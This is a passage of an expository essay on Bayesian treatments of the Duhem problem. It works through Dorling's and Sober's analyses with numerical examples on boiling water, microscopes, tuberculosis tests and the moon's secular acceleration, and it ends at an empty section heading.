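# Bayesian solutions to the Duhem problem: how a failed prediction divides blame between a core hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions

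## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false

Scientists can rarely derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need assumptions about their instruments, their materials and the conditions around them. If the prediction fails, they learn that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call the question of which to blame the Duhem problem, after the French physicist and philosopher of science Pierre Duhem (1861–1916). The theory under test is the *core hypothesis*, h, and a further assumption is an *auxiliary hypothesis*, a. From the late 1970s, several philosophers used probability theory to work out how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each. Their results bear on any dispute in which people keep a broad view despite evidence that seems to count against it, including the dispute over how soon AI will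 match humans at most cognitive work.

At normal sea-level air pressure, pure water boils at 100°C. Suppose a student boils the liquid from a bottle marked "pure water" and reads 103 on her thermometer. Let h be the hypothesis that the liquid is pure water and a the hypothesis that the thermometer is accurate. She also assumes that the air pressure is normal and that her eyesight is good. If all four assumptions were true, she would have read 100, so at least one is false. The bottle may have held salt water, which boils at a higher temperature, or the thermometer may run high, or both may be true. The reading is logically consistent with each of these explanations, so it does not show which assumption is false.

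The textbook account of refutation has no room for this. On that account, as Cuonzo (2006), in *A Paradox Concerning Science and Knowledge*, sets it out, a hypothesis implies some observation, the observation fails to occur, and the hypothesis is therefore false. Put the auxiliary back in, write e for the contrary result, and the argument becomes:

- If h and a are both true, e does not occur.
- e occurs.
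- Therefore h and a are not both true.

The inference is valid, but its conclusion concerns the pair.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, an extract from a book he wrote in the early 1900s, Duhem argued that a physicist always tests a group of hypotheses together. When the prediction fails, at least one of them needs changing, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". He gave the example of a chemist reading a thermometer, who already relies on the physics that connects the instrument's behaviour with temperature.

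Duhem's best case comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, bands of light and dark should appear when a reflected beam met an incoming one in a certain arrangement. He found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that anyone who instead took the average potential energy as the measure, a specific assumption with a physical basis, could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's proposition.

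Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes two similar failed predictions in astronomy, one due to a false auxiliary and the other to Newton's theory itself. In the 1840s Uranus was off the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus. They calculated where the extra planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Leverrier then tried the same approach with Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. He proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. The discrepancy was only about 41 seconds of arc a century (less than an eightieth of a degree),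 and Gillies remarks that blaming some auxiliary would surely have seemed reasonable, though it would have been wrong.

Duhem's claim is fairly modest, but people often confuse it with a much stronger one. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point from physics to all human knowledge, including mathematics and logic, and held that a person can keep any statement, "come what may", by making drastic enough changes to other beliefs. If I believe there are brick houses on Elm Street and see none, I can decide that I am on another street, or that I am hallucinating. Quine did not think such moves sensible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he thought people do, and should, prefer the revision that disturbs the fewest central beliefs. Some later writers dropped this qualification, and the name "Quine-Duhem thesis"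 is often used for the view that there is no principled way to divide the blame, so something other than evidence, such as career interests or politics, must decide which belief to give up.

That view does not follow from anything Duhem showed. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that the impossibility of refuting a hypothesis in isolation does not imply that one can always save it by changing other assumptions. In the boiling-water case, the student can always remove the contradiction just by giving up her belief in the thermometer. But she may not find a replacement assumption that would lead her to expect 103, or she may find one and have no reason to believe it.

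Laudan makes the same complaint against Quine's followers in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. He says they show that it is logically or psychologically possible to hold on to a theory, then draw conclusions that follow only if doing so is *reasonable*. Cuonzo illustrates the difference with a cube-shaped earth, which would cast a square or diamond-shaped shadow during an eclipse. The shadow is in fact round. A defender of the cube could blame the instruments or the behaviour of light, but nobody regards the question as open.

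The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a reply on Quine's behalf, that the rules of good reasoning Laudan appeals to are themselves beliefs, which a person could also revise. I doubt that anyone can answer this without relying on some set of rules. But the worry applies to all justification, so it doesn't particularly support someone who accepts ordinary standards of evidence everywhere else and suspends them when the evidence counts against a favourite theory. Bayesians take the rules of probability for granted and work out what follows.

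### What further evidence adds

*Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018) distinguishes a *logical* and an *epistemic* form of the problem. In the logical form, a person knows only that h and a together exclude e, and that e has occurred. Nobody can solve the problem in this form, because the deduction treats h and a alike. In the epistemic form, which working scientists nearly always face, the person also has information about the separate assumptions, and this can justify suspecting one more than the other. For example, the student may know that her thermometer read 3 degrees in melting ice last week.

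An example from genetics shows how extra information can help identify the false assumption. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crossing hybrid yellow mice gave about 2.55 yellow offspring for every one of another colour, where Mendel's theory predicted 3 to 1. He also could not breed a pure yellow line. Cuénot thought that reproductive cells carrying the yellow factor did not combine with each other. Thomas Hunt Morgan thought that reproductive cells carried a hidden second factor. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died, which meant giving up the unnoticed assumption that all offspring were equally likely to survive. The ratio alone did not show which of these explanations was right. But litters were smaller than usual, as they should have been if some embryos were dying, and this put the blame on the auxiliary assumption about survival rather than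 on Mendel's theory.

Duhem knew that physicists do decide which assumption to reject, and he credited their "good sense", a kind of judgement that goes beyond logic. He admitted that good sense is vague and that in a long dispute each side claims to have it. Dietrich and Honenberger object that good sense, however it is defined, either doesn't determine what scientists should do or doesn't justify their doing it. A perfectly impartial judge with only the deduction to go on would presumably suspend judgement. Duhem's own career also casts some doubt on the method, since, as Gillies points out, he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

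Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, gave a more structured description of what scientists do. Those working in a research programme treat a few central claims as its *hard core* and agree not to aim refutations at them. Around the core they keep a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses, which they alter when a prediction fails, as the Newtonians did with Uranus. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only accommodated results that were already known. But he named no point at which sticking with a degenerating programme becomes irrational, since programmes sometimes recover. Laudan even groups him with Paul Feyerabend among those who concluded that successful and unsuccessful theories differ only in the talents and resources of their advocates. A scientist whose prediction has failed can learn from Lakatos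 that scientists usually blame the belt, but not how much confidence in the core she is still entitled to.

### Probabilities, odds and Bayes' rule

Bayesians measure confidence with probabilities. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes these as a person's levels of expectation, from 0 for practical certainty that a claim is false to 1 for practical certainty that it is true. Frank Ramsey connected these levels with betting. For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5 will take any bet on it at even money or better. People probably don't have an exact probability for every hypothesis they have met, and Strevens more or less grants this. For now, the numbers are a way to make the reasoning explicit.

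Dietrich and Honenberger take the following example from Elliott Sober. A researcher believes that a certain cell is stained (h), but when she looks at it through a microscope, it appears unstained (e). She knows from earlier trials that 6 in 100 stained cells and 98 in 100 unstained cells appear unstained through this microscope.

Her *prior* is the probability she gives h just before she looks. Say it is 0.9. The probabilities of h and of ¬h ("not h") must add up to 1:

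P(¬h) = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

The *odds* on h are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

A *likelihood* is the probability of the result on the supposition that some hypothesis is true. The trials supply two of them:

P(e | h) = 6/100 = 0.06 and P(e | ¬h) = 98/100 = 0.98

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". It is easy to slip from P(e | h) to P(h | e), but these are different quantities. The first is how probable an unstained appearance is if the cell is stained. The second is how probable it is that the cell is stained, given the appearance, and this is what she wants to know. Bayes' theorem connects them:

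P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The same equation holds with ¬h in place of h. Divide one by the other and P(e), which is often hard to estimate, drops out:

P(h | e) / P(¬h | e) = [P(h) / P(¬h)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h)]

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods, and that ratio is the *odds multiplier*. A multiplier below 1 counts against h. Here it is:

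0.06 / 0.98 ≈ 0.061

So the researcher's new odds on h are:

9 × 0.061 ≈ 0.55

Her *posterior*, the probability she should give h just after learning the result, comes from turning the odds back into a probability:

0.55 / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 0.36

She began fairly sure that the cell was stained and should now think it probably is not.

Suppose next that the laboratory has a second, worse microscope, through which 14 in 100 stained cells and 99 in 100 unstained cells appear unstained, and that she does not know which of the two she is using. Let a be the hypothesis that she has the better one, and give it a prior of 0.5. Which microscope she has is independent of whether the cell is stained. The likelihood of e on h is now the average of 0.06 and 0.14, which is 0.10, and on ¬h it is 0.985. When she applies the rule to each hypothesis, both probabilities fall, but h falls much more, from 0.9 to about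 0.48, while a falls from 0.5 to about 0.40.

She could not work out the likelihood of the result given the core hypothesis h without a probability for the auxiliary assumption a, so the Duhem problem arises within the calculation. Evidence about each assumption also enters the calculation there, through the priors and the likelihoods, which is why Dietrich and Honenberger class every Bayesian solution as a solution to only the epistemic form of the problem.

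In a strict Duhem case, h and a together rule out e. Once e has occurred, they cannot both be true, so their posteriors can add up to at most 1. Someone who began with 0.8 for h and 0.7 for a, a total of 1.5, must therefore lower them by a total of at least 0.5. She could take nearly all of it from a, ending with 0.79 for h and 0.21 for a, or she could leave a at 0.7 and cut h to 0.3. Both are consistent with the refutation. A Bayesian solution has to supply a rule for working out from her priors and likelihoods how far each should fall.

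## How the probabilities of the core and the auxiliary change after a failure

To work out how much the probability of each assumption should fall, the student who read 103 on her thermometer can start by listing the possibilities. The liquid is either pure water (h) or not (¬h), and the thermometer is either accurate (a) or not (¬a), which gives four combinations: ha, h¬a, ¬ha and ¬h¬a. She needs a prior probability for each combination and the likelihood of the reading under it. For now, she assumes that the air pressure is normal and her eyesight is reliable.

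Suppose her prior is 0.8 for h and 0.9 for a. She also assumes *independence*, meaning that learning whether the thermometer is accurate would not by itself change her probability that the bottle holds pure water. She can then multiply to get the prior of each combination, which for ha is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

She reads the thermometer to the nearest degree. If the water is pure and the thermometer is accurate, the thermometer cannot show 103, so the likelihood of e on ha is 0. If the water is pure but the thermometer is off, it might show any of several wrong values, and she gives 103 a probability of 0.1. If the thermometer is accurate but the bottle is mislabelled, the likelihood depends on what the bottle holds. Suppose she thinks a mislabelled bottle holds tap water with probability 0.6 and salt water with probability 0.4. Tap water boils so close to 100 that she could not tell it from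 pure water. The boiling point of salt water depends on its strength, and she gives 103 a probability of 0.5. The likelihood of e on ¬ha is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the bottle is mislabelled and the thermometer is off, she again gives 103 a probability of 0.1.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of e | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h and ¬a | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.174 |
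| ¬h and a | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.783 |
| ¬h and ¬a | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.046 | 1 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.046, which is P(e), the probability she gave the reading before she saw it. Dividing each product by 0.046 gives the posteriors. Only one surviving row has h true, so her posterior for h is 0.174, and only one has a true, so her posterior for a is 0.783. She should keep most of her trust in the thermometer and conclude that the bottle is probably mislabelled.

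The same procedure applies beyond thermometers. Strevens points out that a person whose priors are all well defined gets a definite posterior for every hypothesis she has an opinion about, including hypotheses that make no prediction on their own.

### The general formulas

The table also gives a formula for the odds. The new odds on h are the two rows in which h is true, added together, divided by the two rows in which it is false. Independence puts a factor of P(h) in both of the top rows and a factor of P(¬h) in both of the bottom ones. Take those factors outside and the result is:

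P(h | e) / P(¬h | e) = [P(h) / P(¬h)] × [P(e | ha)P(a) + P(e | h¬a)P(¬a)] / [P(e | ¬ha)P(a) + P(e | ¬h¬a)P(¬a)]

The philosopher Jon Dorling used this equation to analyse episodes from the history of science; Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, starts from it. In a strict Duhem case P(e | ha) is 0 and the first term drops out, which leaves this odds multiplier for h:

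P(e | h¬a)P(¬a) / [P(e | ¬ha)P(a) + P(e | ¬h¬a)P(¬a)]

The student's odds on h are multiplied by (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.01 / 0.19, or 1/19. They fall from 4 to 4/19, a probability of 0.174, as in the table.

To get the multiplier for a, swap the letters:

P(e | ¬ha)P(¬h) / [P(e | h¬a)P(h) + P(e | ¬h¬a)P(¬h)]

This comes to 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, so the odds she gives a fall from 9 to 3.6. The swap is legitimate because the mathematics has no separate category for auxiliaries. In Strevens's account, a hypothesis is an auxiliary only because it is used to derive a prediction from another hypothesis. An engineer checking the thermometer against a bottle of water she trusts would treat a as the core hypothesis and h as the auxiliary, and her calculations would be the same.

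Independence shortens the formulas, but the method doesn't need it. Without independence, P(a|h) replaces P(a) on the top line of the equation, and P(a|¬h) replaces it on the bottom. Dorling thinks a suitably narrow reading of the auxiliary would make independence hold in every realistic case he examined, though Strevens denies that it usually holds for hypotheses scientists have already tested together.

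Even if h and a start out independent, the reading makes them dependent. The student now knows that they are not both true, so if she later found that the thermometer was accurate, the probability of h would drop to zero. She therefore can't put her new probabilities, 0.174 and 0.783, into the short formulas when she gets another piece of evidence. She has to carry forward the last column of the table, or go back to her original priors and treat the two pieces of evidence as one.

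### What a higher prior changes

Suppose the student's teacher trusts the supplier more than she does and gives h a prior of 0.99, but agrees with her about everything else. His four priors are 0.891, 0.099, 0.009 and 0.001. The same calculation gives him a posterior of 0.839 for h and 0.153 for a, so he blames the thermometer, whereas the student blames the bottle.

The reading was equally strong evidence against h for both of them, because it multiplied each person's odds on h by 1/19. His odds fell from 99 to 99/19, or about 5.2, and hers fell from 4 to 4/19, or about 0.21.

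The multiplier for h is the same for the student and the teacher because it does not contain P(h), which cancelled when P(h) and P(¬h) were factored out of the brackets. It depends only on the probability of the auxiliary and the likelihoods of the result, and the two agree on these. The multiplier for a also depends on the prior of h, so it is 0.4 for the student and only 0.02 for the teacher. The table below uses the same likelihoods, and the same probability of 0.9 for the thermometer, with a wider range of priors for h.

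| Prior of h | Posterior of h | Multiplier for h | Posterior of a | Multiplier for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 1/19 | 0.900 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.174 | 1/19 | 0.783 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 1/19 | 0.474 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.839 | 1/19 | 0.153 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.981 | 1/19 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

A high prior for the core hypothesis h keeps its posterior high and makes the auxiliary lose more probability, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against h. Someone who says "I was very confident, so this result hardly counts against my view" mistakes what may well be a good reason to still believe h for a reason to think the result was weak evidence.

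Part of the trouble is that large changes near the top of the ordinary 0-to-1 scale look small, which Dorling describes as a kind of psychological illusion. The teacher's probability that the bottle was correctly labelled fell from 0.99 to 0.839, which looks modest next to the student's fall. But the teacher's probability that it was mislabelled rose about sixteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.161, while the student's only quadrupled.

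At the other end of the table, a person who starts at 0.5 doesn't change her confidence in the thermometer. With a prior below 0.5, she would become more confident in it, because she already suspected salt water, and an accurate thermometer would read roughly 103 in salt water. A failed prediction has to lower the probability that h and a are both true, but it need not lower the probability of each.

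The likelihood of e on ¬ha is an average over the rivals to h, here tap water and salt water, weighted by how probable each would be if h were false. The student and the teacher disagree about whether the bottle is mislabelled, but they agree on what it would hold if it were. Real disagreements are seldom confined to h. The teacher's reasons for trusting the supplier might also make him think that a mislabelled bottle would hold tap water, and then his multiplier would differ from the student's. That difference would come from his view of the rivals, and he would need some reason for that view besides his confidence in h.

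### If the pair makes the result improbable but not impossible

Few predictions are as strict as this one. The student took air pressure and eyesight for granted, and if she allows that either might have let her down, ha no longer rules out the reading. Suppose she gives it a likelihood of 0.01 on ha. The term that dropped out of the equation for h now comes back, and the matching term, P(e | ha)P(h), comes back on the top line of the one for a. Her multiplier for h becomes:

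(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.19 = 0.019 / 0.19 = 0.1

That is nearly twice 1/19, and it results from a chance of error of only 1 in 100. Her posterior for h is now 0.286 instead of 0.174, and her posterior for a is 0.812 instead of 0.783. The two add up to more than 1, which is possible because h and a may both be true despite the failed prediction.

The effect is greater still for the teacher. His posterior for h rises from 0.839 to 0.908, and his posterior for the thermometer rises from 0.153 to 0.517. He was so sure of both assumptions that a misreading becomes a serious candidate explanation. Such a slip is safe to ignore only when P(e | ha)P(a) is much smaller than P(e | h¬a)P(¬a). Here they are 0.009 and 0.010, so it isn't. The more probable the auxiliary is, the smaller the chance of a slip must be for a failed prediction to count as a strict refutation.

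Elliott Sober's example of a tuberculosis test has this probabilistic form throughout. Sober, in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), imagines two test kits, one made in Madison and one in Middleton, and a patient called Newman. Let h be the hypothesis that Newman does not have tuberculosis and a the hypothesis that the kit came from Madison. Together they make a negative result 99.8% probable, but the test comes out positive. The likelihoods of a positive result are:

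| | Madison kit (a) | Middleton kit (¬a) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuberculosis (h) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Tuberculosis (¬h) | 0.997 | 0.990 |

Sober uses no priors. In his example, a positive result is far more probable if Newman has tuberculosis, whichever kit the doctor used. The result bears only slightly on which kit it was, favouring Madison if Newman is ill and Middleton if he isn't. Sober offers this as a counterexample to the claim that evidence against a conjunction can never bear differently on its parts.

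Suppose the doctor's prior probability is 0.9 that Newman is healthy (h) and 0.5 that the kit came from Madison. The result multiplies the odds on h by 0.0035/0.9935, or about 1/284, so the probability of h falls from 0.9 to about 0.03. Her probability that the kit came from Madison drops only from 0.5 to 0.495. Practically all the blame goes to the core hypothesis, even though it was much more probable than the auxiliary beforehand, because a rival to it explains the result very well and blaming the kit hardly helps to explain it.

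### How well the rivals explain the result

The strict formula simplifies if P(e | h¬a) and P(e | ¬h¬a) are equal, as they are for the student. In that case, once the thermometer is known to be off, the reading carries no information about the liquid. Dorling argues that something similar holds whenever the auxiliary's failure means that an unknown disturbance has affected the measurement, provided the disturbance is no more likely on the theory than on its rivals.

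Define r as:

r = P(e | ¬ha) / P(e | h¬a)

The top of this ratio is how probable the rivals make the result if the auxiliary is true. The bottom is how probable the core hypothesis makes it if the auxiliary is false. Divide the top and bottom of the multiplier for h by P(e | h¬a)P(¬a), and it becomes:

1 / (1 + r × odds on a)

The multiplier for a becomes r × P(¬h). For the student, r is 0.2/0.1 = 2 and the odds on a are 9. The multiplier for h is therefore 1/(1 + 18) = 1/19, and the multiplier for a is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, as before.

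A less trustworthy auxiliary is one thing that would reduce h's loss of probability under the formula. If the student had given the thermometer a probability of only 0.5, the multiplier would have been 1/3, and if she had given it 0.99, it would have been 1/199. A defender of h can use this only to a limited extent, because scientists, as Dorling remarks, rarely rely on an auxiliary they think is probably false unless they could not calculate anything without it. The odds on a will therefore usually be 1 or more.

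The other possibility is that r is low. This happens if the student keeps her original priors of 0.8 for the water and 0.9 for the thermometer but thinks a mislabelled bottle would almost certainly hold tap water. Nearly all of the probability she gives to ¬h then goes to a rival that predicts 100 as firmly as h does, so the actual reading is as improbable under that rival as under h.

| Probability that a mislabelled bottle holds salt water | r | Multiplier for h | Posterior of h | Posterior of a |
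|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1/19 | 0.174 | 0.783 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1/10 | 0.286 | 0.643 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 1/1.9 | 0.678 | 0.153 |
| 0.004 | 0.02 | 1/1.18 | 0.772 | 0.035 |

In the last row, the probability of h has hardly changed and the thermometer is almost certainly at fault, although the student initially trusted the thermometer more than the label. This time the odds on h really have fallen less, which raising the prior of h could not achieve. Dorling chose the same value, 0.02, for Newton's theory in his study of the moon's motion.

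Because r is a ratio, the precision of the measurement usually cancels out. If the student had read 103.0 on a scale marked in tenths, each of the three likelihoods might have been a tenth as large, and the multiplier would still have been 1/19. Dorling first thought that the precision of predictions in the physical sciences helped explain why refutations often do so little harm to theories in those fields, but he later found that this precision cancels out.

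When r is 1, the multipliers reduce to P(¬a) for h and P(¬h) for a, so whichever hypothesis was more probable loses less. Dorling finds this pattern in experiments designed to decide between two theories, such as Holt's test of quantum theory. Quantum theory predicted certain correlations, and its rivals, which explain the behaviour of particles by hidden properties, ruled them out. Holt found no correlations. An insensitive apparatus would also have found none, so the result had a likelihood of 1 on every combination except the one it refuted. Dorling supposes that Holt gave quantum theory a probability of 0.45 and the adequacy of his apparatus 0.8. The result then lowers the probability of quantum theory to 0.14, but it also lowers that of the apparatus being adequate to 0.69. Dorling suggests that this is why Holt did not publish, even though the result agreed with his expectations. These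 priors are Dorling's guesses, chosen partly to make the case striking, so the example shows that withholding the result could have been reasonable, but not that Holt reasoned this way.

### When a failed prediction raises the probability of the core

If the two likelihoods under ¬a are unequal, a failed prediction can even count in favour of the core hypothesis. The multiplier for h is above 1 whenever:

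P(e | h¬a) > P(e | ¬h¬a) + P(e | ¬ha) × odds on a

If the only other bottles in the student's cupboard hold ethanol, which boils at about 78°C, the thermometer must be off, because an accurate one would not show 103 in either liquid. The error is 3 degrees if the liquid is water and 25 if it is ethanol. If she gives the reading a likelihood of 0.1 with water and 0.01 with ethanol, the multiplier for h is 10, and her probability that the liquid is water rises from 0.8 to about 0.98.

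She reaches this conclusion only because she knows what the reading was. If she had known only that it was not 100, she would have had to take seriously the possibility that the liquid was ethanol and the thermometer accurate, and the probability of h would have fallen to about 0.29. Dorling makes the same point about real experiments, that a theory's probability cannot rise with every possible outcome. So if this wrong reading raises the probability of h, other readings, such as 78, must lower it.

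His most striking historical case is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of 2. The calculation was simple and nobody could think of a disturbance that would explain the discrepancy, so Dorling puts the odds on the auxiliary, that no unknown cause was at work, at 1,000 to 1 or more. Physicists nevertheless took the result as strong support for the theory. The inequality above justifies this if the probability of an effect that size under rival theories was well below 1 in 1,000, as Dorling assumes. He also assumes that the result was quite probable if the theory was true and some unknown cause was interfering. This looks generous, since an unknown cause might have produced many other discrepancies. If that probability were only 0.1, the probability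 under the rivals would have to be below 1 in 10,000 for the result to support the theory at all. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

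## Dorling on the moon's acceleration and the importance of rival theories

Dorling's best-known example, from his 1979 paper *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem*, concerns an observation of the moon. For decades astronomers treated it as a triumph for Newton's theory. After one of them found a mistake in the mathematics, they treated the same observation as a minor difficulty for the theory.

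By the late eighteenth century astronomers knew that the moon seemed to be circling the earth slightly faster than it had in antiquity. After a century the moon is about 10 seconds of arc ahead of where it would be at a steady speed. The lead grows with the square of the time, so after twenty centuries it is more than a degree, about twice the moon's apparent width. Anyone calculating where an ancient eclipse was seen has to allow for it.

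In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the acceleration from Newton's theory. The sun's pull slightly weakens the earth's hold on the moon, by an amount that depends on how elongated the earth's orbit is. The other planets are slowly making that orbit rounder, which weakens the sun's disturbance, so the earth draws the moon in a little closer and the moon orbits faster. Laplace's figure agreed with the observed one.

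John Couch Adams found the mistake in 1853. The part of the sun's pull that acts along the moon's path speeds the moon up in some parts of the month and slows it down in others, and Laplace assumed that these effects cancel. Adams showed in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion* that they don't quite cancel, because the earth's orbit is changing shape. He calculated only the largest term of the correction, about 1.66 seconds of arc, and expected the full correction to be close to it. Fuller calculations lowered the theoretical value to about 6 seconds, which Wilson (2010), in *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion*, puts at about half of the observed acceleration. Arthur Cayley confirmed Adams's result by a new method in *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862), so an error in Adams's algebra was an unlikely explanation for the discrepancy.

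Astronomers did not give up Newton's theory either. In the 1860s Charles Delaunay suggested that friction from the tides was slowing the earth's rotation. Astronomers used that rotation as their clock, and a slowing clock makes whatever it times appear to speed up. By 1879, according to George Darwin's *On the secular effects of tidal friction*, astronomers generally recognized that the tides affected both the earth's rotation and the moon's orbit. But Wilson says that conclusive proof came only in 1939 that a slowing earth explains the missing acceleration. For some seventy years, then, astronomers blamed an auxiliary assumption without conclusive evidence against it. Dorling asked whether this was reasonable.

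### The numbers for the moon

Let h be the part of Newton's theory that Laplace and Adams used, and let a be the assumption that tidal friction and similar disturbances are too small to matter. After Adams's correction, h and a together rule out the observed acceleration, e. Dorling assigns priors of 0.9 to h and 0.6 to a, as a rough description of what an astronomer of the time believed, and treats the two as independent.

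If a is false, some disturbance is at work, but nobody in the 1850s could calculate its size, so it would match the observed figure more or less by luck. Dorling gives it a 1/20 chance of having the right direction and coming within 10% of the right size, whether or not Newton's theory is true.

If a is true and h is false, the likelihood of e depends on the rivals to Newton's theory. Dorling argues that most of the serious ones could not explain the acceleration either. Those whose laws work the same way forwards and backwards in time, as Newton's do, should not produce a lasting acceleration of this kind. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but it is usually far too large. Laplace had shown that one attractive class of them would fit only if gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling therefore gives only 2% of the probability of ¬h to rivals that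 would produce an acceleration of roughly the right size. He regards this as generous, and it includes an allowance for theories nobody had thought of. These rivals have only a 1/20 chance of closely matching the observed value, so the likelihood of e is 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of e | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
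| h and ¬a | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| ¬h and a | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| ¬h and ¬a | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | 1 |

The probability of Newton's theory (h) falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability that disturbances are negligible (a) falls from 0.6 to 0.003. With the ratio r = 0.001/0.05 = 1/50, the odds on h fall by a factor of 1.03 and the odds on a by a factor of 500.

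The probability that Newton's theory is false has hardly changed, but almost all of it is now in the bottom row, where there is a disturbance. An astronomer who preferred a rival theory would have had much the same reason as a Newtonian to blame the tides.

### Why the same figure had counted so strongly for the theory

Until 1853 astronomers believed that h and a together predicted e. Changing the likelihood in the top row from 0 to 1, and nothing else, represents their position. The top row then contributes 0.54, the total becomes 0.56006, and the posteriors are 0.996 for h and 0.964 for a. *The Duhem Problem: The Bayesian Turn*, a thesis chapter that appeared online in 2018, reports the same two posteriors from Dorling's paper. It also notes that Dorling compared the chances of error. The success cut the probability that Newton's theory was false from 1 in 10 to 4 in 1,000, while the failure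 barely raised it.

The success multiplied the odds on h by about 30, and the failure divided them by 1.03. At those rates, about 115 similar failures, each involving a separate auxiliary, would cancel one success. Dorling concluded that a theory could go through a long run of such refutations, with only an occasional success, and still gain probability on average.

The theory had no general protection against failed predictions, and nobody could have relied on such protection before the result came in. Suppose an astronomer learns that the prediction has failed but not what value was observed. The likelihood of failure is 0 if h and a are both true, 0.95 if a is false, and 0.999 if a is true and h false, assuming that the rivals were no more likely to match the predicted value than to match e. Her probability for h should drop from 0.9 to 0.78. It recovers to 0.897 only when she learns that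 the rivals could not explain the observed value either.

The prediction's precision adds a lot to the gain from a success but doesn't affect the loss from a failure. If the prediction had specified only the direction and rough size of the effect, the factor of 1/20 would have been about 1/2. A success would then have multiplied the odds on h by about 4 rather than 30, and a failure would still have divided them by 1.03.

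The gain is also less secure than the loss, because it depends on the same likelihood of 0.001 for e on ¬h and a. Laplace's explanation requires only that the sun disturbs the moon less as the earth's orbit becomes rounder. A rival law of gravity close to Newton's would presumably have had the same consequence. If such rivals made up half the probability of ¬h, the likelihood of e on ¬h and a would have been about 0.5, and the apparent success would have raised the probability of h only from 0.9 to 0.946. Because close rivals tend to fail and succeed with a theory, they reduce both its loss from a failed prediction and its gain from a successful one.

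### Exchanging the priors

The auxiliary would have taken most of the blame even if it had started out more probable than Newton's theory. Dorling at first thought its lower prior was an important part of the explanation, but he changed his mind in his 1982 paper after noticing what happens when the priors are exchanged. If an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of only 0.6 and the absence of disturbances 0.9, the odds on Newton's theory fall from 1.5 to 1.5/(1 + 9/50), or about 1.27, a probability of 0.56. The odds on the auxiliary fall from 9 to 9 × 0.4/50 = 0.072, a probability of 0.067.

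The table below compares this with a case in which r is 1, meaning that the rivals explain the result as well when a is true as h does when a is false.

| Prior of h | Prior of a | r | Posterior of h | Posterior of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
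| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

When r is 1, the less probable hypothesis takes most of the blame, as most people would expect, so swapping the priors reverses the verdict. When r is 1/50, the auxiliary takes most of the blame in all three cases. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, replies that scientists with the opposite degrees of belief would blame the theory, but they would do so only if their likelihoods were reversed as well as their priors.

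A simple rule covers the whole table. Once the result has eliminated the combination of h and a, the posterior of h is just the posterior of the row for h and ¬a, and the posterior of a is just that of the row for ¬h and a. So h ends up more probable than a whenever the first of these rows outweighs the second, which means whenever:

odds on h > r × odds on a

With r at 1/50, the theory would end up less probable than the auxiliary only if the auxiliary's prior odds were more than fifty times the theory's. Dorling concludes that the initial ranking of the two hypotheses matters much less than the alternatives to each and how well those alternatives explain the result.

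### When the rivals explain the result

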